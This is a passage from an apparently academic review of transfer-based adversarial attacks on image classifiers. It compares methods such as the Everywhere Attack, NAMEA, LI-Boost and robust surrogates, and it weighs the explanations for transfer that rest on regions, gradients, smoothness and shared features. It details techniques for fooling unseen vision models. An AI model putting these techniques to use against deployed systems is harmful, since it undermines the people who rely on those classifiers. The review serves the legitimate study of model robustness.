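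How much the masks help against transformers depends heavily on the attack they are added to. The next test uses three CNNs as surrogates, and every attack already shifts, resizes and rescales the image. The figures are average success rates, in per cent, against eight transformers.

| Base attack | Without masks | With learned masks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 76.51 | 83.80 | 7.29 |
| Nesterov momentum | 77.63 | 83.76 | 6.13 |
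| Nesterov momentum with variance tuning | 76.86 | 78.71 | 1.85 |
| Momentum with varied frequencies | 85.91 | 86.46 | 0.55 |

Some of the decline may occur because the last attack already succeeds on 85.91% of pictures, which leaves less room for improvement. But variance tuning, which uses the variation in earlier gradients to steady the current one, starts from about the same success rate as the two simpler attacks and gains far less from masks. So masks may partly have the same effect as other methods of steadying the gradient.

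Wei and Zhao also tried to measure the effect on saliency maps. They treated each pixel above a threshold as a point and calculated how often a point's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. Masking raised this clustering score from 0.179 to 0.212 for Inception v3, from 0.153 to 0.190 for VGG-16 and from 0.20 to 0.23 for ResNet-50. But each score describes a single map, so two models could score the same even if their maps highlighted opposite corners of a picture. The comparison also lacks random masks, which might raise the score too by blanking out parts of the picture.

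### Why changing the background would hurt transfer

Since the perturbation budget applies to each pixel separately, changing the background doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the object. If the background changes had no effect on other models, leaving them out would not improve transfer.

Changes to the background could directly reduce transfer if they made other models more confident of the true label, but this seems unlikely to happen often. An indirect effect is more plausible. Once background changes have helped to fool the surrogate, later gradients on the object are computed from an image that the surrogate already misclassifies, and they may be less useful against other models. With the background hidden, the attack would have to find changes to the object that work on their own. This effect would explain how Wei and Zhao's claim could be true, but their experiments don't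 test it.

### Covering more regions

Two attacks from 2025 respond to mismatched regions by covering more of the image. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) study targeted attacks, which try to make a model give one particular wrong label. Citing earlier research, they say that the regions supporting the true label tend to overlap between models, while those supporting a chosen wrong label vary a lot. If so, mismatched regions are mainly a problem for targeted attacks, but Wei and Zhao's attack is untargeted.

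At each step, the Everywhere Attack divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine blocks at random. It makes nine new images, each showing one block and filling the rest with the dataset's average colour, and attacks them together with the full image. This is meant to put evidence for the wrong label in many places, so that some of it falls in regions the target model relies on.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the target's region the surrogate's region covers:

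$$C = \frac{|R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{surrogate}}|}{|R_{\text{target}}|}$$

The next table compares this coverage, averaged over 200 pictures, with the targeted success rate in per cent. VGG-16 is the surrogate.

| Target | Coverage, plain attack | Coverage, Everywhere | Success, plain attack | Success, Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.3 | 16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.5 | 15.1 |
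| Inception v3 | 0.251 | 0.504 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Coverage and success rise together, and Inception v3 has the lowest values throughout. But almost no attacks succeeded on Inception v3 even when half of its region was covered, so overlap is far from sufficient. Coverage also tends to increase with the size of the surrogate's region. If that region filled the whole image, coverage would be 1 for any target.

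The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because these maps describe pictures that the attack has already altered. When an attack makes the target predict a wrong label, the target's map for that label should highlight the evidence the attack added, so overlap might be a result of transfer. Zeng and colleagues also attribute their gains to local attacks relying less on interactions between distant parts of the picture. Each step also uses ten pictures instead of one, which may contribute to the gains.

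Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, apply a similar idea to untargeted attacks. In one example, ResNet-18 focuses on a snake's belly and Swin on its head and tail, although both classify it correctly. They hypothesise that a perturbation transfers better if it covers the regions that matter to all models.

Their attack cuts the picture into four blocks. It shrinks each block by a random factor of up to 1.3, enlarges it to more than its original size and crops it to fit. It also rotates two of the blocks by up to 26 degrees. At every step, the attack averages the gradients of 20 pictures transformed this way. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, it averaged 83.4% against seven unseen models.

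Two competing attacks in the same test make the explanation less convincing. The first, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), rearranges and rotates blocks of the picture. According to Liu and colleagues, it often moves the surrogate's focus off the object, yet it averaged 79.5%. The second, MaskBlock, averaged only 43.4%, less than the 51.1% for simple random resizing and padding. Strong variation seems to matter more here than keeping the surrogate focused on the object.

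The explanation also relies on a few example heat maps, which can support different explanations of the same attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* attributes its attack's success to more consistent heat maps across models. Its maps show finished adversarial images, while those of Liu and colleagues show the rearranged images used during the attack, so both descriptions could be accurate.

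Smoothness may also play a part. Liu and colleagues found that shrinking a block before enlarging it improved transfer considerably. They say that this removes redundant information and helps the model focus on relevant regions, but it also discards fine detail, which blurs the block slightly.

### Do models with overlapping regions share more adversarial images?

If mismatched regions prevent transfer, adversarial images should transfer more often between models whose regions overlap more. Published comparisons mostly illustrate this idea without measuring it. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) shows saliency maps for a picture of a bird. The maps for most models highlight the head, while the map for MobileNet, a small CNN, emphasises the body and a ViT's gives more weight to the background. The paper suggests that such differences help explain why transfer varies.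 One image can't establish this, and the example fits poorly with the earlier finding that mismatched backgrounds hurt transformers less than a CNN.

*RaPA* (2025) introduces an attack that removes random parameters from the surrogate, and shows heat maps for two targeted examples. The heat maps of the surrogate (ResNet-50) and the target model (ResNet-18) are more alike under this attack than under others. As with the Everywhere Attack, the similarity could result from successful transfer.

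Studies that do calculate correlations have compared features or whole networks. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave the same pictures to pairs of CNNs. They compressed the surrogate's feature vectors into a low-dimensional map, placed the target's vectors on the same map and measured the distance between the two sets. FGSM attacks tended to be more successful when the sets were more similar (correlation 0.56). This moderately supports the idea that shared features help transfer, but it provides little evidence about regions, because two models may represent a feather in the same way but respond to it in different parts of the picture.

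Even similarity between whole networks does not reliably predict attack success. Klause and Bunzel found no correlation between the two for ResNet and RegNet models, using four measures of correlation.

Adversarially trained surrogates test the claim less directly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarial images made with these surrogates transfer better than those made with ordinary ones. Its saliency maps suggest that adversarial training shifts a model from narrow cues to more meaningful features. This fits the idea that an attack transfers well when its surrogate relies on features that many models use.

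It is harder to reconcile with the 2019 account, in which adversarially trained and ordinary models rely on different image regions. The overlap between two models' regions, like their architectural similarity, is the same whichever model is attacked. If too little overlap blocks attacks on defended models, it should also block attacks from defended models on ordinary ones. Adversarial training also changes a model's gradients in other ways, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of regions.

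### Attacks on selected parts of the picture

Confining an attack to part of a picture is closer to a causal test than comparing heat maps. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) did this with three CNNs. For each pair of models, the researchers took 2,000 adversarial images that had transferred and attacked the original pictures again, changing only a central square, an outer frame or a random set of pixels. These areas covered 17%, 28% or 45% of the picture. On average, 76% of the attacks still transferred.

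Attacks were most effective in the centre of the image, where the object usually is. With the smallest masks, the attacks that transferred needed less total distortion in the centre than in the frame for all six pairs of models. For attacks transferred from AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, the average distortion was 5.3 in the centre, 7.4 for random pixels and 10.1 in the frame. But attacks on the frame could still fool models other than the surrogate.

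This experiment doesn't show whether a better choice of region would make failed attacks transfer, because Ozbulak and colleagues started from attacks that had already transferred. They also set no perturbation budget. Confined attacks often changed individual pixels more than the original attacks did, which may have kept the transfer rate high.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* that the important regions differ between model families. They used Grad-CAM to find the areas most important to ResNet-18 in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and replaced them with noise. As they replaced more of these areas, CNN accuracy fell by up to 30%, while ViT accuracy fell by less than 10%. However, the tests with blacked-out pictures showed that ViTs are generally more robust to missing patches, which could also explain the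 difference. A control would have to replace random areas of the same size, and a reverse test would replace the areas most important to a ViT.

Their attack, NAMEA, uses two CNNs and two ViTs as surrogates. Besides the gradient for the whole picture, it computes another gradient after covering the current surrogate's most important area with noise. It then adds the two:

$$g = g_{\text{whole}} + g_{\text{rest}} \odot (1 - M)$$

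where $M$ is 1 in the covered area and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out $g_{\text{rest}}$ lowered average success by 9.2 points, and leaving out $g_{\text{whole}}$ lowered it by 7.4. Taking the additional gradient from the surrogate's important area or from random patches helped less. The random patches were only 56 pixels wide, though, so this control may have used a much smaller part of the picture.

The patch-wise masks remove areas on which models are supposed to disagree, while NAMEA, by Zou and colleagues, gains from attacking areas outside a surrogate's focus. Both could work, since the area outside a CNN's focus contains the rest of the object as well as the background. A snake's head may have little effect on one CNN's prediction and a large effect on Swin's. Discarding a region because one group of models disagrees about it is therefore risky, since an unseen target from another family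 may depend on that region.

### What a causal test would need

A causal test should identify the regions before any attack. Researchers could hide one part of a clean image at a time and record how much each model's probability for the true label falls. A region would count as specific to the surrogate if hiding it affected the surrogate strongly and several other models only a little. The models used to choose the regions could not also serve as targets.

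The next step would be to attack the surrogate while leaving the model-specific regions unchanged. Control attacks would instead leave model-generic or random regions unchanged, matched for area and approximate distance from the centre. Every attack would need the same number of steps and the same access to extra models. Wei and Zhao's masks both hide a region from the surrogate and protect it from changes, so the test should also separate these effects. In one version, the surrogate would receive the whole image but the attacker would not change the region. In another, the region would be hidden from the surrogate.

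Researchers could test the background's indirect effect by taking the changes to the object from a plain attack and from a masked attack, then applying each set to the original image while leaving the background unaltered. If the masked attack's changes transferred better, hiding the background would have improved the attack on the object itself. If both sets transferred equally well, the benefit of masking would have to come from something else.

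The claim is also about overfitting, so the test has to follow an attack from step to step. After each step, researchers could restore the original pixels in the model-specific regions and measure how much the surrogate's loss falls. If the claim is right, this fall should make up a growing share of the attack's effect as further steps reduce success on other models. If the share stayed constant while transfer got worse, these regions would explain the overfitting poorly.

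Finally, researchers could swap masks between surrogates. A mask that removes regions specific to Inception v3 should help attacks computed on Inception v3 more than attacks computed on VGG-16. If it helped both equally, the regions it removes would not be specific to Inception v3.

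## Other explanations for poor transfer

An attack could fail to transfer even if the surrogate and target models relied on the same parts of an image. Both might recognise a bird by its head, but brightening one pixel there might raise one model's loss and lower the other's. Several explanations of poor transfer focus on differences like this rather than on which regions the models use. Some compete with the explanations based on architecture and image regions, while others describe the same failures at a different level.

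### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derived a simple formula for how much a transfer attack raises the target's loss. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels and $g$ the target's. For small changes the target's loss is nearly linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta \cdot g$. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length to $\varepsilon$, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of that length along $\hat g$, which gives

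$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the cosine is 1, so in general the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Most attacks on image models limit the change to each pixel value instead. The best perturbation is then $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, and the same reasoning gives

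$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i$$

Suppose the target's gradients for three pixel values are 4, −3 and 1, and the surrogate's are all positive. The attack raises all three values by $\varepsilon$, so the target's loss rises by $\varepsilon(4 - 3 + 1) = 2\varepsilon$. An attack that matched the signs of the target's gradients would have raised it by $8\varepsilon$.

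In this formula, changes to a region that the target ignores add almost nothing, because the target's gradients there are close to zero. The claim about image regions therefore depends on an indirect effect. For example, early changes to the background may affect later gradients.

Like architectural similarity, the cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry between ViTs and CNNs. The other factor, the size of the target's gradient, can differ between directions. Demontis and colleagues also define a third quantity that can differ: how much the surrogate's loss on a given picture would vary if the surrogate had trained on a different sample of the same data. But they warn against comparing gradient size or variability between different types of model, so neither readily explains the asymmetry.

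They tested the analysis on classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines and on detectors of Android malware. They trained each type of classifier with strong regularisation, which penalises complex solutions, and with weak regularisation. On the digits, the strongly regularised versions were better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Better-aligned gradients were also associated with more similar perturbations and with a larger share of the white-box error remaining after transfer. These results support the formula in a simple setting. The tests included no transformers or ImageNet models, so they don't show how much alignment matters for those models.

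Gradient alignment measures the mismatch between two models, while the explanations based on architecture or regions propose causes for it, so alignment is compatible with either. The two explanations differ on where in the image the gradients should diverge, which researchers could check by computing the cosine similarity between the models' gradients separately for each region. If model-specific regions cause the mismatch, gradients should agree well in the regions that all the models use. If they agree no better there than elsewhere, the mismatch has another source.

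### Smooth surrogates and slight robustness

The formula uses gradients at the clean picture, but an attack with ten steps moves away from it. After a perturbation $\delta$, the surrogate's gradient is approximately

$$\hat g + H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If $H$ has a large eigenvalue, the gradient can turn sharply within the budget, and the attack ends up following local bumps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use the average of the largest eigenvalue as their measure of smoothness. A low value means a smooth surrogate.

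They prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer and argue that it rises with the surrogate's smoothness and with the similarity of the two models' gradients. The bound uses worst-case values over all images, so it indicates the direction of each effect but does not predict a success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why adversarial training on very small perturbations makes networks better surrogates than ordinary training does, while training on large perturbations removes the advantage. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training perturbations grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while the similarity between surrogate and target gradients kept falling. Attacks would therefore transfer best at the perturbation size where the loss of similarity starts to outweigh the gain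 in smoothness.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because the surrogate learns from pictures unlike those its targets learned from. They tested this with data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 had an average cosine of 0.141, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.018 for random directions in such a picture. Training the surrogate with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, or with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered the cosine to about 0.035. Attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 succeeded 79.9% of the time from an ordinary surrogate, 31.3% with the strongest Mixup and 19.5% with the strongest CutMix.

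Similar gradients do not guarantee good transfer. When the target was a VGG16 trained with Mixup, the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients was 0.160 for the Mixup surrogate and only 0.038 for the ordinary one. Yet the ordinary surrogate fooled the target on 69.3% of pictures, compared with 54.4% for the Mixup surrogate. Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which may explain the difference.

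Smoothness alone does not ensure good transfer either. Penalising large pixel gradients during training makes a surrogate smoother, but on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4, attacks made on such a surrogate fooled DenseNet-121 on 63.7% of pictures, compared with 70.7% for an ordinary surrogate. Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), produced a less smooth surrogate than the penalty did, yet reached 88.5%. On ImageNette the penalty usually did better than SAM, and combining SAM with a penalty on pixel gradients generally worked best on both datasets.

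Together, smoothness and gradient similarity accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success between surrogates, depending on the target and the budget. Similarity had the higher correlation with success in most cases. On CIFAR-10, its correlation fell as the budget grew, while that of smoothness rose. For attacks on DenseNet-121, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59 and the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70 as the budget increased from 4 to 16. This makes sense because a larger budget takes the attack further from the point where the two gradients were similar.

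On each dataset, all the surrogates in this analysis had the same architecture, and the targets were CNNs. The results therefore show that training alone can change transfer a great deal, but not how much architecture adds.

Poor transfer could be due to a jagged loss in the surrogate rather than to the regions that models rely on. A jagged loss can trap an attack at a point that fools only the surrogate, even if every changed pixel belongs to an object that all the models recognise. To separate the two explanations, researchers could make a surrogate's loss smoother, then hide parts of clean pictures to confirm that the surrogate still relies on the same regions. If attacks from the smoother surrogate transferred much better, regions could not explain the improvement.

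### Sharpness-aware training of vision transformers

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ with a low loss $L(\theta)$. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(\theta')$$

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This flattens the loss with respect to the weights but doesn't necessarily make it smoother with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that SAM surrogates had gradients more similar to those of networks trained in every other way they tried. They speculate that a SAM network represents the average of many networks, so that attacking it resembles attacking an ensemble.

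They then compared publicly available ViTs with SAM-trained versions of the same architectures. The table gives average success rates in per cent against six CNNs, some adversarially trained, with a budget of 16. In the last column, the attack also uses momentum and random resizing.

| Surrogate | ImageNet accuracy | PGD | Momentum and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
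| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

Architecture can't explain the difference within either pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training ViTs may have limited their transfer, and the table supports this, but it doesn't show that SAM caused the gain. The standard ViTs were pretrained on a large dataset, then trained on ImageNet with Mixup and other strong augmentation, while the SAM versions were trained from scratch. The gain could come from SAM, the change in augmentation or the change in data. Augmentation is a serious candidate because Mixup made CNNs worse surrogates.

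Part of the transfer gap between the families may come from their training recipes rather than their architectures. To test this, researchers could train a ViT and a ResNet with matching recipes, once with SAM and once without. If the usual recipes cause the gap, it should shrink sharply when the recipes match. If the architectural prior causes it, SAM might improve both surrogates, but attacks might still transfer much better within a family than between families.

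### Fragile features that many models learn

Another explanation concerns the features that models learn from their training data. A feature here is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as how strongly a texture is present. Non-robust features help to predict the label but change greatly under tiny perturbations. If models with different architectures learn the same non-robust features from the same pictures, attacks that manipulate those features should transfer.

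Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon examined this idea in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) using targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label. They argue that when such an attack transfers, the two models probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. If the target model makes a different mistake, the models might share a feature but associate it with different classes, or the perturbation might have disturbed something unrelated.

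They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, using ResNet-50 surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training. The attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16. For four of the target models, the table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that received the label the attack was meant to produce. The robustness value is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbations used in training. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a picture, would change each pixel value by less than 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

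| Surrogate's robustness | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 77.9 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Attacks crafted on the ordinary ResNet-50 caused DenseNet-121 to make the same mistake on most pictures, but almost never did so with the transformers. Differences between model families don't seem to fully explain this, because ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of the surrogate's architecture, made the same mistake on only 15.3% of pictures. Similar architectures evidently don't guarantee that two models share features or use them in the same way.

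A tiny amount of adversarial training for the surrogate raised attack success against ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%, even though the surrogate was still a CNN. CLIP was also vulnerable, although it did not learn from ImageNet labels, so models can share exploitable features even when they are trained on different tasks.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer many features or only the few that decide the label. They altered 990 images so that the surrogate's last internal vector for each image moved towards its vector for a target image, and repeated this for ten targets. They then measured the cosine similarity between other networks' vectors for the altered and target images. In ViT, the average similarity was 0.066 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.206 with a surrogate trained to a robustness of 0.25 or 0.5, and 0.086 at a robustness of 5. In DenseNet-121, it also rose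 and then fell, from 0.672 to a peak of 0.726 and then to 0.584.

They conclude that ordinary networks may share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares many features with all of them. They suspect that a very robust network does not rely on fragile features that ordinary targets use. The cosines can be used to compare surrogates but not targets. CLIP's cosine was 0.529 even for the ordinary surrogate, which almost never produced the intended label, so unrelated pictures probably have fairly similar vectors in CLIP.

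The rise and fall matches what Zhang and colleagues found, and the two explanations are compatible. Shared features could be why gradients align, while smoothness affects whether an attack can find and exploit those features. The shared-features explanation differs from the architectural one only on where the similarity comes from.

To test this, researchers could hide a faint texture that predicts the class in the training images, much as Caro and colleagues hid a frequency signal. They would train a CNN and a ViT on images with the same texture, and a second CNN on images with a different one. Attacks from the first CNN should transfer better to the ViT if shared features matter most, and better to the second CNN if architecture matters most. Putting the same texture in different corners for two models would separate the effect of shared features from that of shared regions, because the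 models would share the feature but not its location.

Targeted attacks measure only one kind of agreement. Researchers could also run untargeted attacks and record which wrong label each model gives. If the labels often matched, that would suggest that the models use shared features in the same way. Frequent disagreement would mean that models can respond quite differently even when the attack success rate is high.

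### Robust surrogates in both families

*Defense That Attacks* extends the evidence to ViT surrogates. It uses three small CNNs and ViT-Tiny, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, to attack larger models of both kinds. The perturbation budget was 2 in training and 16 in the attacks. The table gives the targets' accuracy in per cent after the attack, averaged over surrogate-target pairs, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

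| Direction | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | Robust surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

Robust surrogates did better in every row except one, where the ordinary ViT-Tiny did better than the robust ViT-Tiny against an ordinary ViT-Base. The paper attributes this to the two ordinary ViTs having very similar features. The ViT-to-ViT figures come from a single pair of architectures, so they may not apply to other transformers. The paper's text gives 11.95% rather than 6.9% for the robust pair, but only 6.9% fits the paper's overall average.

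Robust targets resisted attacks made with ordinary surrogates well but were highly vulnerable to attacks made with robust ones. The attacks did not cause all of their errors, because their average accuracy on clean pictures was about 64%, compared with 78% for the ordinary targets. Still, attacks between robust CNNs cut accuracy from 64% to 9%. Adversarial training usually shrinks a model's pixel gradients, which by itself should weaken every attack on it. The robust models' gradients must therefore agree closely enough to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues found higher similarity between adversarially trained CNNs than between ordinary and adversarially trained ones.

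Architecture still seems to matter when the CNNs and ViTs share a defence, robust training. Robust CNN targets classified 9.0% of pictures correctly after attacks from robust CNNs and 23.8% after attacks from the robust ViT. For the robust ViT target, these figures were 19.3% and 6.9%. The ViTs were trained with a different optimiser and image cropping from the CNNs, which may account for part of this gap.

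The paper's saliency maps suggest a reason for these results. For a picture of an ostrich, the map of the robust DenseNet-121 highlights the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version's map emphasises feather texture and patches of background. The background patches fit the idea that ordinary attacks waste perturbation on model-specific regions, but the feather texture doesn't, because feathers are part of the ostrich. There, the models differ more in the kind of cue they use, texture or shape, than in its location.

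The maps also illustrate the idea but don't measure it, because the paper describes them only for CNNs and reports no overlap scores. They are made with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The attack in these experiments also uses integrated gradients, so the maps are not independent evidence of what the surrogate responds to.

Robust training changes a surrogate's smoothness, its features and the regions it relies on all at once, so the success of robust surrogates doesn't favour one explanation over the others. An experiment could restrict the attack on a robust surrogate to the regions that the ordinary version relies on. If the attack kept its advantage, a change of region could not be responsible. If it lost most of its advantage, while the same restriction hardly affected the ordinary surrogate, the result would support the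 claim about regions.

### A preference for simple functions

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. If most models share this bias, the simple parts of a surrogate's behaviour should resemble those of other models, while the more complicated parts should be specific to the surrogate. Attacks made on surrogates with a stronger simplicity bias should therefore transfer better.

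Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured the bias in CLIP models. They gradually replaced one frequency band of a picture with the same band from another picture and recorded how much the model's class score changed along the way. Their measure is

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}}$$

where each $S$ is the change in score relative to the size of the change in the picture. A high ratio means that the model responds mainly to gradual changes, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a preference for simple functions.

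After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.18 for ViT-B/16, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. This order fits the earlier evidence that ViTs depend more on low frequencies. But the two ResNets differ by a larger factor than ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 do, so model family alone doesn't explain the bias.

The transfer results give the explanation little support. Chang and colleagues strengthened the bias in ResNet-50 by replacing its activation functions with smoother ones, which raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.39. Averaged over PGD and FGSM, attacks from the modified model lowered ResNet-101's accuracy by only 1.5 points more than attacks from the original. A similar change to ResNet-101 improved transfer to ResNet-50 by 1.0 point, while a milder version made it slightly worse. With about 5,000 images per test, differences this small could be partly due to chance. The study didn't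 test transfer to or from the ViT.

Simplicity bias is an inductive bias, so it is a version of the architectural explanation rather than an alternative to it. Measured this way, it is hard to distinguish from a preference for low frequencies, and smoother activation functions may also make the loss smoother. It is an alternative to the claim about regions, however, because a model can respond to a region in a simple or a complicated way.

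The study's other adjustment raises or lowers a ViT's ratio by rescaling its normalisation layers. Researchers could use it to give a ViT and a ResNet the same ratio, then compare how well their attacks transfer to other models. If simplicity were the main cause of the gap between the families, most of the gap should disappear. If the gap remained, some other part of the architecture or training would have to explain it. Checking whether the models' regions stayed the same would also test the claim about regions.

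### Perturbations that survive a small shift

Moving a photograph by a few pixels rarely changes its label, but moving an adversarial perturbation by a few pixels while the photograph stays in place often makes the attack fail. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, suggest that this sensitivity is related to poor transfer. They define the local invariance of a perturbation as

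$$I(x, \delta, k) = \frac{1}{(2k+1)^2} \sum_{-k \le i,j \le k} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x + T_{ij}\delta) \ne f(x)\big]$$

where $f$ is the surrogate's predicted label and $T_{ij}$ moves the perturbation by $i$ pixels horizontally and $j$ vertically. With $k = 1$ there are nine positions, including the original one. A perturbation that fools the surrogate in six of them scores 0.67.

Liu and Wang computed this score on ResNet-50 with $k = 5$ for a range of published attacks. Attacks with higher scores tended to have higher average success rates against nine ordinary models, one of which was the ResNet-50 itself. They then changed the momentum attack so that it raised the loss for many shifted copies of the perturbation, and transfer improved as they allowed larger shifts. Covering every shift of up to five pixels takes 121 gradients per step instead of one, so their finished method, LI-Boost, averages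 a random sample of them:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\delta J(x + T_n\delta,\, y)$$

The correlation does not establish the cause. A strong perturbation that fools the surrogate by a wide margin should survive shifts better than a weak one, and should also transfer better. Smoothness has a similar effect. Moving vertical stripes one pixel wide sideways by one pixel reverses the pattern, while the same shift hardly changes a broad patch of light or dark.

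LI-Boost is also closely related to the translation-invariant attack by Dong, Pang and colleagues. At the first step the perturbation is zero, so adding a shifted copy of it leaves the picture unchanged. The gradients being averaged are then copies of the clean-picture gradient, each shifted by a few pixels, and their average is a blurred gradient. The two methods differ only in later steps, when the shifted perturbations produce different pictures. Part of LI-Boost's benefit may therefore come from blurring, and part from averaging over varied inputs. A useful control would average the same number of gradients over pictures with random noise and match the smoothness of the final perturbations.

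A lack of local invariance is a symptom of overfitting rather than a cause, so it is compatible with several of the other explanations. But it does point to a limit of the claim about regions. A shift of five pixels leaves most of a perturbation inside the same 32 × 32 patch that Wei and Zhao's masks keep or drop. If the attack then stops fooling even its own surrogate, it depends on the exact positions of pixels within a region, and choosing better regions would not remove that dependence.

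For a ViT surrogate, shifting the perturbation could also test whether the architecture is responsible. A 16-pixel shift lines the perturbation up with the patch grid again, while a shift of 15 or 17 pixels does not. If the patch grid makes ViT attacks fragile, they should succeed clearly more often after a 16-pixel shift than after a 15- or 17-pixel one. Otherwise, success should decline steadily with distance.

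## Comparing the attacks under the same test conditions

Most of the success rates so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks, and each paper uses its own choice of targets, settings and competing attacks. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares over a hundred attacks under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 ImageNet pictures resized to 224 pixels, a budget of 16, ten steps for ordinary attacks, and momentum unless an attack replaces it.

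Each finished image is tested on 13 models. Eight have no defence: four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defended. One is adversarially trained, and another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The remaining three use HGD, NRP and DiffPure respectively to clean the image before it is classified.

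The published average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. Leaving out the surrogate lowers the average for Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) from 61.7% to 58.6%. The average also doesn't show whether an attack works on CNNs, transformers or defences, so the tables below separate these groups.

### Attacks made on a ViT

The table gives mean success rates in per cent, calculated from the benchmark's results for each target. The transformer column covers PiT, Visformer and Swin.

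| Attack | CNNs | Other transformers | Defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 58.3 | 59.6 | 37.9 | 53.6 |
| Shuffled patches | 63.0 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 56.4 |
| Virtual Dense Connection | 63.9 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 59.3 |
| Token Gradient Regularization | 68.9 | 68.5 | 44.3 | 61.7 |
| Adaptive Token Tuning | 70.1 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| Forward Propagation Refinement | 73.1 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 62.1 |
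| Redundancy attack | 84.3 | 85.8 | 57.7 | 75.6 |

The benchmark has no plain momentum result for this surrogate. The closest baseline comes from Liu and colleagues, who introduced the redundancy attack and tested the same eight undefended architectures with the same budget and number of steps. Their plain momentum attack averaged 47.9% over the seven unseen models. The weakest attack in the benchmark's table, Pay No Attention with PatchOut, averages 58.8% over the same seven, so all the attacks in the table probably improve on plain momentum.

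Virtual Dense Connection adds paths for the attention gradients that TGR weakens, yet the two attacks perform almost equally well against other transformers. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that deep attention gradients mainly harm transfer between transformers, although TGR is 5 points better against CNNs.

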